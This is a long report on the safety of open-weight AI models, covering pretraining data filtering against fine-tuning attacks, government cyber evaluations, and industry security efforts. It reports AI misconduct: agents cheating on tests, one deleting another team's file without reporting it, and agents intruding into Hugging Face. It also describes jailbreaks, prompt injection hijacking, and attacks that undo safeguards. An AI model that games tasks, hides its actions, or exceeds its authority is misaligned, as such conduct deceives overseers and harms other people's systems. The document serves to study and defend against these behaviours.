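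Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors and cost roughly $70, assuming $2 per processor-hour. The researchers point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be the bottleneck. WMDP's data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. However, nobody knows how good that material would have to be.

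EleutherAI therefore claims resistance rather than robustness in its blog post on *Deep Ignorance*. It expects that training on enough high-quality text would undo the filter's effect, and hopes the filter will hold against people who have little such text. The University of Oxford's announcement (2025) was less careful, quoting Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, as saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The team's own results contradict this, because fine-tuning raised the filtered models' scores.

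### When the user supplies the information

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when both were given it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

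In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered less than it might seem, because someone who can find the right papers can read them without a model. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) now considers that a mistake. He knows how to program, but AI agents that run his experiments still help him a great deal. Similarly, a capable model could help someone who already has the papers. He worries that the study was "too rosy" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. He mentions the Chinese developer Moonshot as a possible example, whose published results for a filtered Kimi model look weak to him.

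### What the team released, and who paid

The release contains 18 models: the unfiltered one and 17 with different filters or other safeguards. Most come with copies saved during training, 101 from the first stage or 11 from the second, so researchers can see when a model learns something. EleutherAI also published the code, the unfiltered training text and the test questions. It withheld the filtered data as a precaution, so anyone who wants to train on it has to redo the filtering. The models add little risk because they are less capable than existing open models of the same size. They have little use outside research because they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves.

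All the models had identical training settings, apart from the filters and the safeguards added later, so a difference between the filtered and unfiltered models is good evidence of the filter's effect. That effect is much harder to measure without a matched model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), an outside test of Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences, found signs that the model had acquired knowledge about how harmful viruses are, although its developers had filtered its training data. The testers compared Evo 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, rather than a matched unfiltered model, so the result suggests that some knowledge got through but can't show how much the filter kept out.

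Training a matched pair is expensive. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one of these models, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion training tokens, needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 16,000 hours, which would cost $32,000 at $2 an hour, not counting failed runs or salaries. By comparison, repeating a fine-tuning attack on the published models takes 34 processor-hours.

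Donors and public bodies covered part of the cost. The cloud company CoreWeave donated processors to EleutherAI for developing the filters, and the fine-tuning attacks ran on Isambard, a British computing cluster maintained by the GW4 group of universities and the Met Office. EleutherAI argues that companies have the resources for such studies but keep their training methods secret from competitors and from people who might sue over copyright.

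The model card invites outsiders to look for cases in which filtering works less well than the paper suggests. The potential audience is small. The page for the unfiltered model shows 225 downloads in a month, compared with more than 3 million for gpt-oss-120b.

### An earlier safeguard that failed outside tests

Earlier work gave good reason to ask for such checks. In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) presented TAR, a training method meant to keep a safeguard in place through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The paper called TAR the first method to prove robust under the team's own red teaming. That December, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined several published safeguards, including TAR, and warned against relying too heavily on them in their current state.

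Several features of the original tests had made the safeguards look stronger than they were. The results could change with the random seed or with small differences in the fine-tuning setup, so success in a few similar runs was weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against other attackers. A damaged model could also score as safe. As O'Brien and colleagues note, TAR made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and a model that has trouble answering anything will also do badly on dangerous questions.

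Tamirisa and colleagues had thanked five members of the later team for useful discussions, but the faults became clear only when other people ran the tests. This is the clearest case so far of an open release leading to the correction of a safety claim. It also influenced the next experiment, in which O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because of the re-tests, and attacked their own models with more fine-tuning steps than any comparable study they could find had used.

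O'Brien and colleagues also re-tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for habits such as insulting people, which require no particular facts.

### Re-tests of the filtered models

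Policymakers soon heard about the filtering result through a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The update stated that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo other techniques for protecting open models, and that filtering appears more robust.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the reasoning behind Deep Ignorance in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They showed that a model can quickly relearn something it has no information about, using a model with a single weight, a. Its input x is either +1 or −1, its output is ax, and the right answer is x. When a = 0, the output is always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and the model is right every time. The model learns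 quickly because its input already contains what it needs. In a large model, general biology might play a similar part.

They then fine-tuned EleutherAI's unfiltered and strongly filtered models for 293 steps, three times each. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the unfiltered model reached 60.0% and the filtered model 45.3%. They also rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, which changed none of its answers but altered how it responded to training. After fine-tuning, the rewritten model reached 54.0%, so a change that took little effort had removed more than half of the gap. Rewriting the unfiltered model to learn more slowly lowered its score to 42.7%, below that of the original filtered model.

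Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights were written, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions used for fine-tuning (69.3% against 68.9%) but was still 6 points behind on the others. With only three runs, that gap is uncertain. Slowing the unfiltered model shows that a test can be misleading, but not that filtering is useless, because an attacker would choose whichever form learns fastest. The experiment also covers only about 3% of the steps in EleutherAI's longest attack, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. The correction is still serious because the original tests did not account for this kind of attacker.

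*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* evaluates three other open models and makes a related criticism. It argues that tests that consider only fine-tuning are incomplete, because users can get around some safeguards without changing the weights, which takes fewer resources than fine-tuning.

Other researchers have used the release for different purposes. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing what a model has learned back to its training text, fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on biology and estimated which words raised its score. A model with little prior knowledge of the subject suits this work because most of what it knows afterwards must come from the new text. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as the baseline to improve on. In one set of comparisons, restoring the unwanted subject took 1.8 to 3 times as much fine-tuning when it had been suppressed during training as well as filtered.

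### Whether the result holds for larger models

The leading open models have far more than 6.9 billion weights and train on much more text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. If a filter misses one dangerous document in a hundred, a model that needs only a few examples may still learn the subject from the documents that remain.

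The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The larger the model, the smaller the share of its original training compute needed to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. This share fell faster for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, so filtering's relative advantage grew with size. In the largest models, restoring the knowledge after filtering out whole documents, as EleutherAI did, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after unlearning. Filtering out individual tokens raised this to 13 times. The study covered a different subject from EleutherAI's and compared filtering with a different safeguard, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that the tenfold advantage EleutherAI found may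 not apply elsewhere.

Companies have reported mixed results. According to O'Brien, Anthropic's findings were similar to his, whereas OpenAI's were negative. A review by Casper and colleagues also describes the filtering of gpt-oss as ineffective, though OpenAI did not publish enough about its method for anyone to say why. Casper, O'Brien and several others worked on both the review and the EleutherAI study, so the review's generally favourable view of filtering is not independent support for the study.

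A reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a model with a good enough understanding of chemistry and biology might work out the missing knowledge itself, and that a filter could prevent this only by removing science that people need. The small models in these studies reason too poorly to test this objection, which becomes more important as open models improve.

### Hardware and shared facilities

Outsiders could test larger models if they had the hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on one processor. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fine-tuning every weight commonly requires about 16 bytes per weight, which raises the number of processors to 200. Methods that need less memory adjust only a small part of the model, but a test that used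 only those methods could miss what a better-equipped attacker would achieve.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service in the United States, lets people share the cost of running large models. As described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, specifying which of the model's internal states to read or change. NDIF then runs the experiment on a copy of the model that it has already loaded and that many users can share. The paper also surveys published machine-learning research and finds a growing gap in the study of large models' internals.

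NDIF is mainly a service for running models, so it suits research on internal states better than long fine-tuning attacks. Current figures for its capacity and waiting times are hard to find. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart that a German team tried out in a feasibility study at a university computing centre in Erlangen, with advice from NDIF's staff. For fine-tuning tests on the largest open models, researchers still need time on a large cluster such as Isambard or a donation from a company that owns one.

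## Evaluations made without the developer's help

Governments can test a model with public weights without anyone's permission, and they can afford hardware that most universities lack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has published results from a series of tests of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit SaferAI and several security companies have tested some of the same models.

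The developers do not appear to have asked for any of this work, and some of it fills gaps in their own published results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking when it released the model in June 2026. That fits RAND's finding that most open-weight model families met none of its evaluation standards.

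### What CAISI measured

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

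DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5. It fell short most clearly in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, but nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. It was also cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, so the earlier complaint about cost no longer held.

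According to the July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It chose a compressed copy that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that copy to its own customers. To check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had weakened the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and reproduced the results. Some of the model's main scores, in percent, were as follows.

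| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attack the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repair bugs in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
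| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, based on standard benchmarks whose questions are public. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. GLM-5.2 reached 86% of Opus 4.8's score on the public SWE-bench Verified but only 69% on PortBench. Training on the public questions could explain this gap, but so could a weakness at rewriting whole programs, which PortBench tests. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see PortBench.

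CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing to turn many scores into a date. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved a task 50% of the time would now solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models on 15 benchmarks and found GLM-5.2 about as able as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A separate fit for hacking matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

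A single ability score works well if models that are better at one thing are better at everything. GLM-5.2 was half a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and 19 points behind on PortBench, so its overall position depends on how many tests of each kind CAISI includes. The Decoder points out that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows China falling further behind, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The choice of tests may also explain this disagreement.

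CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights, so they presumably had to use a hosted version. According to TechInformed, the hosting arrangements meant they could run only some of their tests, and the estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone. CAISI reported a score of 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. TechInformed also reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, so it was capable of some kinds of hacking despite failing at browser exploits.

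The American models in that comparison averaged 76.2%, but the agencies did not name them, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Two weeks earlier, the best model in CAISI's own table, Mythos Preview, had scored 57.2%. Readers cannot tell whether the unnamed group included a stronger model or the test conditions had changed.

### Four to seven months behind

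The British estimate, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, appeared the same month. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

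A longer test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success would not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. The institute ran each model ten times and did not use the developers' own services to run the open models.

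| Open model | Evaluator | Tasks | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Several subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | None given (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
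| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Both agencies found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and they used largely different tasks, so that result is fairly solid. The headline range of four to seven months is less solid because it leaves out V4 Pro's performance on the network. There, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading closed model of its time. The institute gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

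UK AISI also says the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for open models released between January and September 2025. Those earlier figures come from internal tests, so outsiders have to rely on the institute's account of them.

An open model can be only a few months behind a closed one and still be much less capable than the newest closed models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind Opus 4.6, but it scored less than half as high on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which had come out two months before it, in April. The institute describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and does not claim to know when open models will make similar jumps.

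Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may have come close to Mythos Preview by August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench and counted complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That would make the lag about four months. Barry of Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and put the same model six to seven months behind.

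### When refusals hide ability

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

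Refusals can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a closed model receives 100 hacking tasks, refuses 90 and solves 8 of the other 10, while an open model attempts all 100 and solves 40. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the closed model scores 8% and the open model 40%, so the open model looks five times as capable. If the tester leaves refusals out, the closed model scores 80% and looks twice as capable as the open one. Neither 8% nor 80% measures the closed model's ability, because the 10 tasks it attempted may have been the easiest. Its true score could be anywhere from 8%, if it could have solved none of the 90 tasks it refused, to 98%, if it could have solved them all. If it had refused all 100, the range would be 0% to 100%.

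The refusal rates, 90% for the closed model and 0% for the open one, also mislead. They make the open model look far more dangerous, but a model that agreed to everything and solved nothing would also refuse nothing. The closed model's 8% score is the relevant one for someone who can use only the company's ordinary service. Predicting what the next open model will do requires knowing what the closed model could achieve without refusals.

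CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off, which only the companies can do on their own services. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's help, but it needed those companies' cooperation to compare the model fairly with its rivals. An organisation without such an arrangement may have to stop where SaferAI did. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training. OpenAI had removed these refusals when testing gpt-oss before release, but CAISI did not remove them from GLM-5.2, and it describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

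Evaluations of the same model can also report very different refusal rates depending on how they frame requests. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI then set, which involve building attacks but state no ill intent.

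### Why results for one model disagree

Entrants in OpenAI's contest found that a model's answers can depend on who hosts it. A host may, for example, add hidden instructions or compress the weights to save money. CAISI warns that its results could differ from those of tests run on Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service, especially on security and safeguards.

Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how to format an answer, and scores fell by 5 to 10% without it. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of 30 competition problems, which placed it third among the five models in CAISI's table. A fall of that size would have put it last if the other models' scores had stayed the same.

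An agent's software plans its steps, runs its tools and manages its memory, so the software can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. CAISI uses a simple general-purpose agent, while the Israeli company A Security put seven models inside its own system of four cooperating agents to look for flaws planted in web applications. Two open models did best, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find each flaw at least once in three runs.

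The results did not fully reverse the usual ranking of open and closed models. Each test application had 14 flaws, so a score of 93% means finding 13 of them, and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 12 on average. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. A Security also had to restrict DeepSeek to one hosting route after trouble with another provider.

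Security companies often test models inside products they sell, which makes it hard to separate the model's performance from the product's. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, matching some closed setups, while Claude Opus running in Graphistry's own software solved 35. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* presents this as a sign of how much the software matters, but the models were also different.

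How hard the testers try also affects the results. The UK institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When testers attack a model, more effort tends to lower its score. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none worked. A program that kept inventing and refining new attacks eventually succeeded, though GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed ones.

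Models sometimes get the right answer by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this when the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability. One agency's figures for the same model can also change without an obvious cause. CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4% in early July and as 24% about two weeks later, in the comparison with Kimi K3. The difference is small, but some widely reported differences between models are also small.

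### Gray Swan's hazard tracker

Gray Swan, which ran the 2025 contest on 22 unnamed models, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. It scores open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Five cover topics such as reward hacking, hidden instructions, and chemical and biological misuse. The other 12, which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia, cover business concerns such as data protection and bias (Gray Swan, 2026).

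Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the reward-hacking benchmark tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. In OpenAI's contest, gpt-oss-20b behaved similarly when entrants asked it to delete files.

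OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of scenarios, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. iAfrica reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but that two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of scenarios. Buyers therefore can't assume that a closed model will be more honest. Publishing the weights does not in itself make a model cheat, and the companies' training more likely explains the difference.

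Google also had the best results on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in what a model reads. Attackers got through to Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, another open model, at 94.3%. These figures are higher than the risk from a single attack. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack and 2.3% to about 0.16%. Real attackers can try many times, so the 15-attack figures are a fair warning for a company whose agent reads email all day.

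The contrast between open and closed models is better supported on this test. It matters most to people who run a model themselves, because they have only the protections the developer trained into the model unless they add their own. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that these users need to know the model has reasonable alignment by default.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private evaluations for AI laboratories. Nvidia helped write 12 of the benchmarks and makes models that the tracker can rank, though its last place on prompt injection suggests that the partnership did not lead to lenient treatment there. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI ranks first.

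A less obvious bias may come from companies training on similar attacks. As sponsors of Gray Swan's 2025 contest, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received all the attacks from it. Gray Swan designs its prompt-injection tests with help from the same community of attackers and from its research with laboratories, so companies that have trained on the earlier attacks may be better prepared for the tracker's. Their models would then be safer against those attacks, but the scores would overstate their resistance to unfamiliar ones. Publishing results for attacks from people outside Gray Swan's community would show how much this matters.

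### Whose interests the tests serve

CAISI is part of the US government, which sees Chinese AI as a rival to American industry. Its first DeepSeek announcement included warnings about US national security alongside the test scores, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda, which members of Congress certainly have. A joint report issued in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at great public expense. The report recommends building an American alternative and argues that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is possible, since a hidden backdoor might respond only to a secret phrase. But if a clean result is no evidence of safety, testing can only count against a model.

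CAISI later called GLM-5.2 probably the best open model in the world at its release and found it harder to hijack than other open models, which does not read like propaganda. British testers agreed with CAISI's estimate on hacking, although they are close allies who work with it. The best protection against bias is that anyone, including a laboratory in Beijing, can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, or the tests of American models with their filters off.

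Politics can affect when results are published as well as their content. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. By contrast, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 was public within days.

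Companies that evaluate other developers' models have their own interests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. This comparison flatters Anthropic's own product. They also found that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview at building browser attacks, which is less flattering but still supports the company's case for restricting powerful models. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the concern about its abilities doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

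### Whether the developers hear

The developers have said little in public. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond when a reporter asked about tests by the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to have answered CAISI's reports publicly either. They may still have read the reports closely, since these are free and contain measurements that the companies had not published.

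A developer needs access to an evaluator's tests to check for itself whether a fix worked. Z.ai can learn from CAISI that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but the questions are private, so Z.ai cannot run them on its next model. The hijacking test is also private. CAISI has good reason to keep dangerous questions private, and a developer could train on any it received. CAISI could still test a new version for the developer and report the change, but the two would have to be in contact, which they are not when an evaluation is uninvited. ExploitBench, which tests models on building browser attacks, is public, so Z.ai could have found for itself that GLM-5.2 refused none of those tasks. The safeguards on GLM-5.3, released the same summer, were still weak in Anthropic's tests.

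Many of these results are useful even if the developer ignores them. A company choosing between models can avoid one that obeys hidden instructions, or add a filter. The UK institute wrote its estimate largely for people who defend computer networks. If open models match today's best closed models in four to seven months, defenders have about that long to find and repair the weaknesses that the closed models can already exploit.

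## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its exchange of findings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. To trace the intrusion, Hugging Face's security team first sent its logs to closed models through the providers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that CAISI evaluated the same month, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Fortune (2026) reported that this use of a Chinese model drew more attention than the break-in.

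Eleven days after the disclosure, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of organisations that would develop and share open tools for AI security. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, makes a stronger claim in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which says the defenders could fix the problem only because they had open models. Hugging Face's own account supports a smaller claim, that GLM-5.2 allowed it to do the analysis without the closed models and much faster than usual. A monitoring system that already used AI raised the alarm, and the staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against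 safeguards on closed models, and it did not name the models that had refused.

A provider of closed models could help in such cases by approving security teams in advance to use a version with fewer filters, much as American developers switched off their filters for CAISI. The defenders would still have to send the provider their logs. The incident is good evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but not that publishing weights makes a model safer, because nobody was testing GLM-5.2 itself.

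### Members and absentees

Reports differ on how many members founded the alliance, partly because the list kept growing. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* gives 27 members, while the Linux Foundation named 37 on launch day, including itself and Nvidia. By late October, Nvidia's announcement listed 122 "inaugural partners", including Amazon, although Nvidia had welcomed Amazon as a new member on 4 August in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The launch-day list is probably the better guide to who founded the alliance.

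Members include Microsoft, IBM, the security company CrowdStrike, the French model developer Mistral, and EleutherAI, which released the Deep Ignorance models. Nvidia's list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, although the alliance's main example depends on a Z.ai model. At a conference in Prague, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was asked about OpenAI's absence. He replied that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies and that the alliance might not want some applicants, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). He did not say whether OpenAI had applied.

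The American companies absent from the alliance cooperate on security elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia belong to the Coalition for Secure AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) describes the coalition's launch. On 2 September 2026, about five weeks after the Open Secure AI Alliance launched, Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation, which promised neutral governance.

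### Defending software and testing models

Most tools members have contributed either use AI to protect ordinary software or restrict what AI agents can do. Only a few test the models. The table gives examples of each kind.

| Tool | Contributor | What it does | Tests a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH | Microsoft | Uses several AI agents to find software bugs and prove that an attacker could exploit them | No |
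| VulnHunter | Capital One | Uses AI agents to check the security of code | No |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE, among others | Verifies the identity of agents and services | No |
| OpenShell | Nvidia | Restricts what an agent can see and do | No |
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores weights in a file that cannot run hidden code | No |
| Garak | Nvidia | Checks a model for data leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks | Yes |
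| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates red teaming | Yes |
| Trustworthiness evaluation | Cognition | Measures alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones | Yes |

The work on software builds on Akrites, a project the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June. Its members pay for a shared team that repairs and discloses vulnerabilities in widely used open-source programs. Their maintainers can publish patches, but a fault that Garak finds in an open-weight model will remain in existing copies.

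Companies that share a testing tool don't necessarily share their results, so several could run Garak on the same open model and find the same fault without reporting it. The alliance does not appear to have published a joint evaluation of any open model. Cognition's work comes closest to a shared finding, since Nvidia reports that the work showed further training could reduce the risks in derivatives.

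Some of the contributions would probably exist without the alliance. Microsoft published PyRIT in 2024. When GitLab, a company that sells software-development tools, joined in October, it described source code and security documentation that it had already made public, and an opportunity to share practical work from its AI and security teams (GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026)). Anyone can use the published tools, whether or not they belong to the alliance, so the tools are close to a public good. What members learn when something goes wrong is harder to describe that way.

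### What companies would report to SAFE

The alliance plans to share those lessons through the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft rules, and the Linux Foundation invited comments on them on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Model developers, companies that use AI, hosting and cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent security researchers could take part. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

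Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so. They would also report certain near misses. A mistaken belief that the target was only a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting, a rule that covers the kind of failed test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

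- Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- SAFE would receive a confidential first report within four business days.
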